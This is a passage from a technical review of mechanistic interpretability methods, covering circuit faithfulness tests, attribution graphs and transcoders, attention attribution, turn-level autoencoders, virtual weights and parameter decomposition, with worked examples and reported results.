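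Franco and colleagues treat these descriptions as suggestive, because a language model both wrote and judged them. ACC++ does not trace what caused an MLP layer to write a signal. As Makou and colleagues point out, the study did not run circuits from one cluster on prompts from the other, so it doesn't show whether the mechanisms are interchangeable.

The clusters also vary between models. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits* covers fairly small models, while *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* uses a different method to group prompts in Qwen2.5-7B and a Llama model. In those two models, prompts with either order of the names fell into the same cluster, and passive sentences mostly formed a separate one. The groups found in GPT-2 small therefore may not suit another model.

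Wang and colleagues found the indirect-object circuit using a dataset that contained both orders of the names, and averaged over them. Miller and colleagues found that the circuit recovers consistently more of the model's logit difference when the indirect object is the second name, which an average score does not show.

### The worst inputs

An average can also hide rare failures. To find them, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, compared three published circuits with the full models, using a million pairs of prompts for each circuit. One prompt in each pair was the input, and the other supplied the values for everything outside the circuit. They measured the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the model's. If the model is almost certain of a word, a divergence of 0.59 means that the circuit gives that word a probability of about 55%,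 and a divergence of 5.15 means about 0.6%.

| Circuit | Average, matched pairs | Largest, matched pairs | Average, any pairs | Largest, any pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.59 | 8.83 | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 1.38 | 9.97 | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Year comparison | 0.08 | 0.60 | 2.09 | 5.31 |

In the matched pairs for the indirect-object task, both sentences mentioned the same place and object, as in the original dataset. In the other test, the researchers paired prompts without this restriction. They argue that this is fair because places and objects play no role in Wang and colleagues' explanation. But replacing everything outside the circuit with values from a sentence about a different object also gives the model conflicting information, and the KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary. In several of the worst cases, the circuit's top prediction was "them"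 rather than a name, whereas Wang and colleagues had set out to explain how the model chooses between two names.

The failures on matched pairs are therefore stronger evidence against the circuit. In one sentence about Stephen and Jacob that ended "Jacob gave a necklace to", the model scored "Stephen" higher, while the circuit scored "Jacob" much higher. Such failures were rare, since 99% of matched pairs had a divergence below 2.5. The circuit did especially badly on sentences about a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that romantic objects activate components outside the circuit, though they did not identify any. Their dataset contained only eight objects, and some of the worst cases involved a basketball.

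The year-comparison circuit did much better. Even in its ten worst cases with freely combined prompts, its most likely answer matched the model's. It failed all three of Shi and colleagues' statistical tests, so a circuit can fail strict tests and still match the model closely on every input tried.

Random sampling can show that failures are uncommon, but not that they never happen. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that about 1,050 independent samples are enough to put an upper limit on the 99th percentile of the divergence with 95% confidence. This does not limit the divergence in the worst 1% of cases, and it applies only to prompts like those in the sample.

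Such tests are harder to compare when they use different methods of ablation. Miller and colleagues reviewed seven studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. The choice of method can also make a good search seem to fail. In an earlier test, three automated searches had failed to recover the circuits of hand-built transformers, but all three succeeded perfectly once Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuits with the same kind of ablation as the searches used. Two searches can therefore disagree because their ablation methods define the circuit differently.

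### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

The indirect-object circuit is also the best argument that a local explanation can be useful beyond its dataset. Wang and colleagues found the circuit using sentences that never repeated both names. They correctly predicted from their explanation that the model would make more errors on sentences that repeated both, and its error rate rose from 0.7% to 23%.

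This is stronger evidence for the explanation than another high faithfulness score on the original sentences. The researchers predicted a particular kind of error in the intact model, so the result cannot be a side effect of ablation. The control, an extra mention of the other name, also makes it unlikely that the longer prompt caused the errors. However, the model still chose correctly 77% of the time. If it only discarded repeated names, it would have had no basis for choosing between two of them and would have been wrong about half the time. The change was in the predicted direction, but some other part of the computation must account for most of the correct answers.

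This kind of prediction tests a mechanism researchers have already found. It can't reveal a second mechanism that is inactive on both the old and new inputs.

### What different circuits and stable circuits imply

When two searches return different circuits, the most informative next step is to test each circuit on the data used to find the other. If both work equally well, as they did across word frequencies, the circuits may differ only in which of several redundant edges each search kept. If they don't, the model may be using different mechanisms, and it is worth looking for what each search missed. The test should include only the edges each search selected, because extra edges can make even a poor circuit seem to transfer.

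Finding the same circuit repeatedly is weak evidence that it is complete, because every search may miss the same dormant backup. The most stable edges also may not be enough to perform the task. In Makou and colleagues' largest model, the edges common to all five conditions recovered only 14% of the circuits' accuracy, because the circuits relied heavily on edges that varied from one circuit to the next.

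## What a graph of one prompt shows and omits

A search over a dataset averages across prompts, and the average can hide differences between them. Attribution graphs avoid this by explaining one prediction at a time, such as "Austin" after "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". A graph shows which features were active on the prompt, how much each contributed to the others, and how they led to the output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic developed the best-known version in *Circuit Tracing*. They applied it to an 18-layer research model and to the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

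In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the method to study Haiku. In their graph for the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also shows a more direct link from Dallas to "Austin". To test the Texas step, they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland. Haiku then answered "Sacramento".

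### Replacing neurons with features

Single neurons in an MLP layer often respond to many unrelated things, so Ameisen and colleagues trained a more readable substitute. A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, using a small number of active features. It differs from a sparse autoencoder, which only rebuilds a set of activations, because it imitates the computation that turns one set into another. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one:

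predicted MLP output at a layer = sum of (activation × output vector for that layer), over the active features in that layer and earlier ones

A feature is active only when the residual stream matches its input vector closely enough to pass a threshold. Training penalises both inaccurate predictions and large numbers of active features. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with about 88 active at each token, and a normalised error of about 11.5%. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active at each token, and an error of 21.7%.

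Features that write to many layers shorten the paths through a graph. The average path from the prompt to the output had 3.7 steps with a separate transcoder for each layer and 2.3 with a cross-layer transcoder. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders gave a chain of seven features that all represented Copenhagen, which the cross-layer transcoder merged into features in the first layer. The merged graph is easier to read, but it can lose real steps. The longer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other from layer to layer, which the merged graph did not show.

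The replacement model is the original model with every MLP layer swapped for the transcoder's predictions, while attention runs normally. Ameisen and colleagues found that the largest replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. They used only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easy cases. Small errors also compound, because an error at one layer changes the input to all the later ones.

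### Exact on one prompt

A copy that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor basis for an explanation. The researchers therefore correct it separately for each prompt:

1. They run the original model and record its attention patterns (how much each head attends to each token) and the scaling factors in its normalisation steps.
2. They hold those values constant in the copy.
3. At every layer and token, they add the difference between the real MLP output and the predicted one, also as a constant.

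The result is called the local replacement model. The corrections make its activations and logits match the original model's exactly on the chosen prompt, even if the transcoder is poor. Suppose an MLP layer outputs 5 and the features predict 4, so the correction is 1. If a researcher changes an earlier feature, the real output might fall to 2 while the prediction falls only to 3. The local replacement model still adds 1 and gets 4, twice the real value.

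Ameisen and colleagues compare a graph of one prompt to a Taylor approximation, which uses a function's value and rates of change at one point to estimate it nearby. For example, the straight line that matches *x*² at *x* = 3 is 9 + 6(*x* − 3). At 3.1 the line gives 9.6 and the true value is 9.61. At 5 the line gives 21 and the true value is 25. Similarly, a graph may describe the model well for small changes to its prompt's activations and badly for large ones.

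Each prompt needs its own graph, because the attention patterns and corrections change from prompt to prompt. In a review of attempts to replicate the method, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and colleagues from several organisations call the graphs "execution traces", which can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not, directly, how it adds numbers in general. Graphs for similar prompts can also be hard to compare. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and found no feature active on all twelve.

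### Edges and pruning

Freezing attention and normalisation removes most of what makes the model hard to analyse. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains, it eliminates the nonlinear steps in both, so one feature's direct effect on another passes only through linear operations. The weight of an edge from feature *s* to feature *t* is

edge = activation of *s* × combined weight of all direct paths from *s* to *t*

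A direct path can run along the residual stream and through attention heads, but not through other features. Suppose a feature at the word "Digital" has an activation of 4, a head gives that word an attention weight of 0.5, and each unit the head carries adds 0.3 to the input of a later feature. The edge between the two features then has a weight of 4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. The weights of the edges into a feature add up to its total input, before the threshold. Edge weights are exact for the local replacement model, whereas attribution patching only estimates effects.

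The formula also determines what a graph leaves out. An inactive feature has an activation of 0, so all its outgoing edges are 0. The attention weight of 0.5 is a constant, so the graph does not explain it. The weight would stay at 0.5 if a researcher ablated another component, even when the real head would attend more strongly. Backup name movers attend more strongly when the name movers are ablated, so a graph with frozen attention would miss the increase.

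Besides features, the nodes include the prompt's tokens, the possible outputs, and error nodes, which represent the corrections. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the graph doesn't explain where the corrections come from.

The graph of even a short prompt can have millions of edges. To prune it, the researchers ignore the signs of the edges and rescale each node's incoming edges to sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and a node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output. They keep the most influential nodes that together account for 80% of the total influence, then keep the edges that account for 98% of what remains. This typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes. The removed nodes are individually weak but together supply about a fifth of the influence, so pruning could remove a mechanism spread over many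 weak features.

Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features instead of errors. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features or tokens, with more weight for influential nodes. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only paths from the prompt to the output that avoid error nodes. Before pruning, a representative graph for "Examiner interviews are available via" scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Pruning lowers both scores because the removed nodes count as errors. At the default pruning setting, a graph for an acronym prompt had 55 nodes and a completeness score of 0.70. A looser setting kept 236 nodes and raised the score to 0.87.

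This score depends only on what was active in one run of the intact model. A dormant backup contributes nothing to that run, so a graph could omit it and still score perfectly. The score therefore does not measure completeness as Wang and colleagues defined it for circuits, which requires a circuit and the model to behave the same after the same parts are removed from both.

### Testing a graph against the model

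A graph describes the local replacement model, so researchers treat its implications for the original model as hypotheses. They test these hypotheses by suppressing or boosting features in the original model, usually in groups with related meanings, and checking whether later features and the output change as predicted.

In a broader test on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graph and measured the effect on later features. The rank correlation between the influence in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72. They also made the same change in the local replacement model and the original model and compared the results. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over the following layers. The sizes of the changes diverged even more than their directions. The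 researchers suspect that the frozen normalisation is partly responsible.

Some of the supporting evidence is weaker than it looks. These experiments keep attention fixed, so a direct edge is almost certain to be confirmed, because the graph and the experiment calculate the same linear effect. Only effects that pass through intermediate features really test the graph. The researchers often had to push features to negative multiples of their normal values before the output changed, and they usually reported the range of layers with the largest effect. They think they needed such large pushes because the features capture only part of each mechanism.

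A transcoder can also predict a layer's output correctly by a different method from the one the model uses. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting algorithms, many of which produce the same sorted list. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a small logical model with a known circuit. The transcoder replaced a multi-step circuit with a sum of one-step circuits that gave the same answers. Shorter paths therefore don't always mean a better explanation. The loss of the Copenhagen and Denmark steps may be an example of the same problem in a language model.

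Lindsey and colleagues report that graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though this is a rough judgement. Their published case studies come from those successes, and even there, they say, their findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Three kinds of omission account for many of the failures.

### Why attention went where it did

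For some prompts, most of the computation is choosing which token to attend to. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in what year World War II ended and offered three options: (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph for its answer, "B", mostly showed information moving from the letter B in the question to the output. It did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step determined which token the attention heads attended to, and the graph omits how that choice is made. Investigating by hand, the researchers found three features that were active on correct answers and played a crucial role.

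Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover this step. Before softmax turns them into weights, a head's attention scores depend on the residual stream at two positions: the query, where the head writes its output, and the key, where it may read. If each stream is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs:

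attention score = sum of (activation of *i* × activation of *j* × how well the head matches *i* with *j*)

Here *i* is a feature at the query position and *j* is one at the key position. Other terms cover constants and the part of each stream that the features do not reconstruct. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs, so the researchers sort them by size and examine the largest.

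Researchers also need to know which attention heads carried each edge. This is difficult with transcoders because an edge may cross many layers, and the number of possible routes through the heads grows exponentially with the number of layers crossed. Kamath and colleagues switched to sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream at every layer. Each edge then crosses only one layer, and they can divide it exactly among that layer's heads, the MLP and the direct connection.

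For the question about World War II, the important heads responded to "correct answer" features at option B. They tended to attend to correct answers in any context, but more strongly when the prompt called for a multiple-choice answer. Suppressing these features at option B and adding them to another option shifted the model's answer. The features explain why the heads attended to B, but not how the model worked out that 1945 was correct. Some of the inputs to the "correct answer" features came from other tokens, and error nodes hid them.

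In another case, most of the explanation was in the attention heads. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the features that signalled a true or false statement received input from fairly similar features at the word "banana", but different heads carried that input. One set attended to "banana" when the colour matched, and the other set when it didn't. When the researchers replaced "yellow" with "red" in the inputs to these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

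Kamath and colleagues also found signs of self-repair. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". To prevent this, they had to change what 3% to 10% of the attention heads responded to. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many. They suspect that other heads normally compensate by attending to "Sally" when the altered heads stop. If so, the usual practice of freezing attention during validation makes a mechanism look easier to disrupt than it is in the intact model.

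The method still explains attention scores better than it explains where a head attends. Softmax sets the attention to each token by its score relative to the others, so a head may attend to one token because another scored badly. The researchers can inspect the negative contributions but have no automatic way to find the important ones. Switching to autoencoders also makes effects through MLP layers nonlinear, so that part of the graph may be even more specific to its prompt.

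*CLT-Forge* (2026) describes an open-source library that still freezes attention, and lists adding the extension as an important next step. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains the model further so that its heads attend to fewer tokens. To account for 90% of the attention effects behind each edge, the retrained GPT-2 needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions. The graphs are simpler, but they describe the retrained model, which may work differently from the original.

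### Computation hidden in error nodes

When too much of the computation lies in error nodes, a researcher can't trace the graph back to the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for a program that would find and extract passwords, and they scrambled the letters and capitals in the request. Haiku refused. The graph contained features related to refusal just before the response, but almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes. The researchers could see that refusal features were active but not what had activated them.

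They did not find this surprising, because the text was unlike most of what the transcoder had seen in training. An average score on ordinary text may therefore be a poor predictor of how well the method works on unusual prompts. The review of replications also reports that error nodes often prevent researchers from tracing important circuits.

Better transcoders reduce the problem gradually. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) shares a fixed number of active features among all the layers, so some layers can use more than others. Over 100 prompts, its graphs averaged 0.902 for completeness and 0.617 for replacement, compared with 0.894 and 0.577 when every layer had the same number. These averages come from a different model and different prompts from Anthropic's example, so the higher completeness score does not measure progress since 2025.

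Training a replacement to match the model's final output more closely doesn't necessarily make its features explain more of the computation. In one experiment in the review, further training reduced the KL divergence between GPT-2's predictions and its replacement's from 0.33 to 0.20, but the graphs' replacement score, which measures how much of the computation the features explain, fell slightly from 0.723 to 0.705.

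### Features that something else switched off

Graphs normally include only active features, but a model's answer can depend on a feature being inactive. Lindsey and colleagues found an example by asking Haiku which sport each of two people plays. For Michael Batkin, Haiku apologised and said it could find no record of a sports figure with that name. For Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball".

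The apology came from a group of "can't answer" features, which are active by default when Haiku responds to a user. Features for familiar names and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features. On the Jordan prompt, these features were weak or inactive, so an ordinary graph would show why the model chose basketball over other sports but not why it answered at all. When the researchers boosted the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt, Haiku named a seemingly random sport.

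The same mechanism helps explain a mistake Haiku made. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper that he did not write. Some "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. Strongly inhibiting the "known answer" features eventually made Haiku decline to answer.

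The researchers found the suppressed features by comparing prompts about known and unknown people. They could then add those features to a graph and trace what had kept them inactive. This method works only if someone thinks of a contrasting prompt on which the features are active. Ameisen and colleagues suggest a more general search, which would ablate active features and look for inactive ones that are "one ablation away" from becoming active.

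Suppose a "can't answer" feature becomes active when its total input is above 0. It receives 3 by default and −4 from a feature for a familiar name, so its total is −1 and it stays inactive and is missing from the graph. If a researcher ablates the name feature, the total rises to 3 and the "can't answer" feature becomes active. But if two name features each contribute −4, the total is −5, and ablating either one raises it only to −1. The researcher would have to ablate both to activate the "can't answer" feature, so a search that ablates one feature at a time would miss it.

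Conditional co-ablation uses similar reasoning to find backup heads, and it also takes a lot of compute when a researcher doesn't know what to remove first. With 235 active features per token, a 20-token prompt on Haiku has about 4,700 features to ablate one at a time and about 11 million pairs. Ameisen and colleagues proposed the one-ablation search without testing it, and the review lists finding important suppressive edges as an open question. Attention attribution partly helps by showing when a pair of features lowers a head's attention to a token, but it doesn't identify features that would have been active without suppression.

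### Long conversations

Graphs also become unmanageable as prompts get longer, because every token adds more active features. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) notes that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them for uninteresting details such as syntax.

In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) reduced the number of nodes in the graph by averaging the residual stream over each turn of a conversation (one message from the user or the assistant) and training sparse autoencoders on the averages. For a conversation of 10 turns and 250 tokens, analysed at four layers with 128 features each, the graph has about 5,000 nodes if features are computed per turn and 128,000 if they are computed per token.

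Averaging also changes what the features represent. In one conversation from a dataset of real chatbot transcripts, the chatbot wrongly claimed that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. When the researchers ran this answer through a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, one of the active turn-level features represented incorrect answers to this kind of puzzle, while the strongest token-level features represented only digits and numerical reasoning. But turn-level features lose detail. A language model matched a list of features to the correct one of ten texts 74% of the time with turn-level features and 95% of the time with the best token-level ones.

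Der and colleagues used the method on a 14-turn conversation from the same dataset, in which the chatbot refused the user's requests, then complied, and finally produced repetitive nonsense. The full graph had 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million edges, and pruning left about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 edges. Working back from the nonsense by hand, they found a feature for attempts to override safety rules and, further back, features from earlier turns for nuclear weapons and AI safety disclaimers. With token-level features, they traced the nonsense to chemical names and JSON, a data format. This is a plausible account of one conversation that the researchers chose.

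Broader tests were less favourable. On 300 other conversations, Der and colleagues added a small push along a feature's direction and compared the effects with the weights of the strongest edges. The effects and weights almost always had the same sign, but their sizes correlated less for turn-level features than for token-level ones, and the correlation fell as conversations got longer. Turn-level graphs also had lower completeness and replacement scores, so more of the computation was in error nodes. A hybrid autoencoder, trained to reconstruct both single tokens and whole turns, had the highest scores.

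Turn-level features make long graphs readable, but they do not reduce the error or reveal suppressed features. Averaging over a turn can also make brief events harder to see. If a signal has a strength of 10 at one token in a 250-token turn and 0 at the others, its average is 0.04. A mechanism that responds to a single rare word could disappear from the graph even if that word determined the answer.

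## Explanations meant to cover the whole model

An attribution graph explains one prediction, and even a large collection of such explanations may not explain the whole model. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. For every text in a dataset, a researcher invents a separate set of weights that gives the model's output on that text, and declares those weights responsible for that text alone. The collection matches the model perfectly on the dataset, but it is only a lookup table. The researcher could build it without examining the model's internals, and it doesn't predict the model's output on a new text.

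A global explanation has to hold on inputs that researchers did not use to build it. It also has to remain correct when several parts of the model change at once, and to account for contributions that are individually weak. Bushnaq and colleagues go further, saying that a full explanation should be an algorithm that could run in place of the model. An attribution graph doesn't meet this standard because it records how strongly one part influenced another but not the function that connects them.

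### Combining explanations of single prompts

The smallest step beyond one prompt is to vary its wording. Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, look for the features behind a fact by editing a model's weights so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, then comparing its attribution graphs before and after the edit. Their software can also pool the results from several wordings. It adds up each feature's score over all the tokens in a prompt, divides by the prompt's median, and drops any feature that became stronger on some wordings and weaker on others. It then takes a power mean:

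pooled score = (average of score^ρ over the prompts)^(1/ρ)

Setting ρ to 1/2 favours features that matter on many wordings, and setting it to 2 favours features that matter a lot on a few. A feature that scores 1 on each of four prompts gets a pooled score of 1 either way. A feature that scores 4 on one prompt and 0 on the other three gets 0.25 when ρ is 1/2 and 2 when ρ is 2. The lower setting therefore reduces the noise from single prompts, but it also lowers the rank of any mechanism that operates on only a few of them. Friedman and Song released this tool without evaluating it.

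Another approach is to examine many unrelated prompts, but this is slow because a researcher can spend an hour or two labelling one graph. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model group the features in each graph by meaning. This cost about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for a larger one. The groups included the intermediate state or country for 97 of 100 prompts similar to the one about Dallas.

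They then annotated graphs of Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter Google model, for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets. A second language model rated how interesting the graphs were, and the researchers read ten of them and found two interesting. In one of the two, Gemma completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water, and when Gemma continued, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River".

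This finds promising examples with little effort, but it produces a thousand separate explanations and no method for combining them. The annotation also covers only the nodes left after pruning, which numbered 40 to 80 per graph in this experiment. On arithmetic prompts, the labels were too coarse to capture known structure.

A rare trigger could also be absent from the sample. To have a 95% chance of including a trigger that occurs in a fraction *p* of prompts, a researcher needs a sample of about 3/*p* prompts. For a trigger that occurs once in a million prompts, that means about three million graphs, which would cost about $150,000 to annotate at 5 cents each. Even then, pruning could remove the mechanism, or the rating model could leave its graph out of the few it selects for a person to read. If the trigger never occurs in the source being sampled, a larger sample doesn't help.

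### Virtual weights and interference

A model's weights are the same for every input, so an explanation based on them would not need a sample of prompts. Transcoders make such an explanation easier to attempt. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* that the connection between two transcoder features stays constant across inputs, whereas a connection through an ordinary MLP layer depends on the state of its neurons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) used such constant connections to analyse circuits from weights in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*.

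Elhage and colleagues defined virtual weights between layers. Ameisen and colleagues define them between features of a cross-layer transcoder, as a dot product:

virtual weight from *s* to *t* = (sum of the output vectors of *s* for the layers before *t*) · (input vector of *t*)

Multiplying this by the activation of *s* gives the part of an edge in an attribution graph that stays within a single token position. The part that travels through attention heads also depends on where the heads attend, which changes from prompt to prompt.

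The main difficulty is interference. Millions of features share the residual stream, so almost every pair has some virtual weight between them. That weight can be large even if the two features are never active on the same text, and then it has no effect on the model's behaviour. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the connected features had no clear relation to games.

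To filter out interference, they multiplied each virtual weight by a measure of how often the two features are active together. They call the result target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

TWERA from *s* to *t* = virtual weight × average of (activation of *s* × activation of *t*) / average activation of *t*

The averages run over a large sample of text. Together they give the typical activation of *s*, with more weight where *t* is strongly active. If the two features are never active together, this value is zero and the link disappears. For the game feature, the filter removed many unrelated links and kept the links to another feature for game names and one for ultimate frisbee.

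The filter also removes inhibitory links, because a feature that completely suppresses another is never active at the same time as its target. Consider three features with links to the same target:

| Source feature | Virtual weight | Typical activation when the target is active | TWERA | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | Helps to activate the target |
| Unrelated | 3 | 0 | 0 | None |
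| Suppressing | −4 | 0 | 0 | Keeps the target inactive |

The unrelated feature and the suppressing feature get the same score. A global circuit could therefore omit Haiku's features for familiar names, which suppress its "can't answer" features. Ameisen and colleagues recognise this problem and compare it to the absence of inactive features from graphs of single prompts.

TWERA also gives a low score to a rare cause of a common event. Suppose a trigger feature has an activation of 10 but is active in only one in 10,000 of the cases where its target is active. If the target is equally active in all those cases, the trigger feature's average activation across them is 0.001, so even a large virtual weight gives a tiny TWERA. Conversely, Ameisen and colleagues found links with extremely small virtual weights and high TWERA values. The filter therefore does much more than remove interference,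 and its results depend heavily on the text used for the averages.

Even so, TWERA links contain some information about what features do. Anthropic's interpretability team compared two features that both seemed to represent green. One feature's strongest links led to features for hexadecimal colour codes, and the other's led to features for naming colours. When the researchers asked the model for the colour of grass, inhibiting the green feature linked to colour naming changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the one linked to codes had no effect. When they asked for the hexadecimal code for green, inhibiting the feature linked to codes changed the answer to the code for blue.

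The researchers repeated the comparison with ten groups of three to five similar features, only one of which affected a given answer. A Claude model ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to affect the answer. A score of 0 means the right feature always came first, and random guessing would average 0.5. The model scored 0.457 when given only texts that activated each feature, and 0.381 when also given the features' downstream links. Adding a list of the words each feature promotes brought the score to 0.355. The links helped, but the rankings were still closer to guessing than to a perfect score, and ten groups is a small test.

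### Two-digit addition

Ameisen and colleagues obtained a readable global circuit by restricting it to a narrow domain. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99 and kept only the features that were active on at least ten of them. They could then describe each feature completely within this domain by plotting its activity on a grid, with one number on each axis. Most of the virtual weights between these features made sense.

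The circuit has three main kinds of feature. Some detect one of the two numbers being added, either exactly or approximately. Lookup-table features detect a combination, such as one number ending in 6 and the other in 9. Sum features represent a property of the answer, such as ending in 5. For 36 + 59, one path computes the last digit, 5, and another computes an approximate sum, near 92. Together they give 95.

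The lookup-table step is necessary because of how features work. A feature adds up the contributions of the two numbers and becomes active if the total is above a threshold, which we can take to be zero. For any such feature,

input for 1 + 4 + input for 2 + 3 = input for 1 + 3 + input for 2 + 4

because both sides contain the same four contributions. If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so the feature must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. No feature can therefore detect that a sum is 5 directly from the two numbers, and the model needs an intermediate step.

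The results of the interventions mostly matched the circuit's predictions. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6 in 36, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the units column. By the same pattern, suppressing the features for the final 9 in 59 should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91.

Restricting the domain reduces interference without the main disadvantage of TWERA. A feature stays in the circuit if it is active on enough of the sums, whether or not it is active at the same time as the features it connects to, so the circuit can include inhibitory links. But the researchers must be able to list the whole domain, and they still exclude features that are active on fewer than ten of the sums.

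It would be hard to do the same for a less structured behaviour. When the researchers labelled the addition features from ordinary text, they made many mistakes, such as thinking that the feature for endings of 6 and 9 was for answers ending in 5. The grids revealed these errors. Features related to refusing requests have no equivalent grid, and Ameisen and colleagues expect the problem to be much worse for them.

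### How many features can researchers read from weights?

*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) measured how far weights alone can explain individual features. Its method, WeightLens, compares a feature's input vector with the vector for every token in the vocabulary and with the output vectors of earlier features. It keeps only the unusually strong matches, then runs each candidate token through the model to check that the feature becomes active.

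WeightLens found a description for 58.8% of the features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. Many of the other features depend on context, so no single token reliably activates them. In Gemma and Llama, the share of features with a description was lowest in the middle layers.

The inputs that WeightLens described for a feature usually activated it, but descriptions based on activations in a large dataset were better at identifying features that respond only to the inputs described. A feature that WeightLens links to a particular word might therefore also respond to something the method did not find.

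A companion method, CircuitLens, deals with features that depend on context. It collects texts that activate a feature, traces which earlier tokens contributed through attention heads, and groups the texts by their shared causes. In layer 7 of Gemma-2-2B, it found an average of 4.5 groups per feature, which suggests that one feature can activate for several reasons. CircuitLens does need a dataset, however. Its descriptions were competitive with those of earlier methods with 24 million tokens, and were best with 2.3 billion.

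### Splitting the weights into components

Virtual weights connect the features of a transcoder, which may not work the same way as the model it imitates. Parameter decomposition avoids this problem by splitting the model's own weights into components that add up to them. Each component should be as simple as possible, and most should be unnecessary on any one input.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first such method, attribution-based parameter decomposition. Each component was as large as the entire network, so a thousand components would need as much memory as a thousand copies of the model. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reports that attribution-based decomposition recovered the known mechanisms of toy models only within a very narrow range of settings.

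Their own method, stochastic parameter decomposition, splits each weight matrix *W* into much smaller pieces:

*W* ≈ *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each piece reads one direction of its input, *v*, and writes in one direction, *u*. For each input, auxiliary networks estimate each piece's importance, *g*, between 0 and 1. During training, the method multiplies each piece by a random number between *g* and 1 and penalises any resulting change in the model's output. The lower *g* is, the more a piece can shrink, from not at all at *g* = 1 to any amount at *g* = 0. A second penalty keeps *g* low, so that as few pieces as possible count as important. The method recovered the known mechanisms in several toy models, including some that were too difficult for the earlier method.

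In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues applied a stricter version to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. This version shrinks unimportant pieces at random and also searches for the combination that damages the output most. The decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, and an average of 205 were important at each token. Many had recognisable roles, and pieces in the attention layers typically spanned several heads.

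Testing combinations rules out the lookup table. Suppose one set of pieces explains the model's output on one text and a second set explains its output on another. The union of the two sets must then give approximately the right output on both texts. The lookup table would fail this test because the weights invented for the second text would disrupt the output on the first.

The decomposition meets this requirement only in part. The original model had a loss (a measure of prediction error) of 2.71, and the decomposed model had a loss of 2.94 to 3.02 when it kept only the important pieces. This gap is larger than it looks, because the original model had already reached 2.94 after about 12% of its training. A longer search for damaging combinations also found supposedly unimportant pieces that drastically change the output when removed together. The KL divergence from the original model was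 0.83 after 20 steps of search and above 25 after 160.

Some failures of this kind may be harmless. Unused pieces add small errors that normally cancel out, but a search can remove just the errors that point in one direction, so the rest no longer cancel. Bushnaq and colleagues do not know how robust local explanations must be before researchers can safely combine them.

The method can also miss dormant backups, because it never removes a piece it has marked as important. If it marks the main component as important and the backup as unimportant, every combination it is allowed to remove leaves the output unchanged. Two components that cancel each other are easier to detect, because removing either one alone changes the output, so the method marks both as important.

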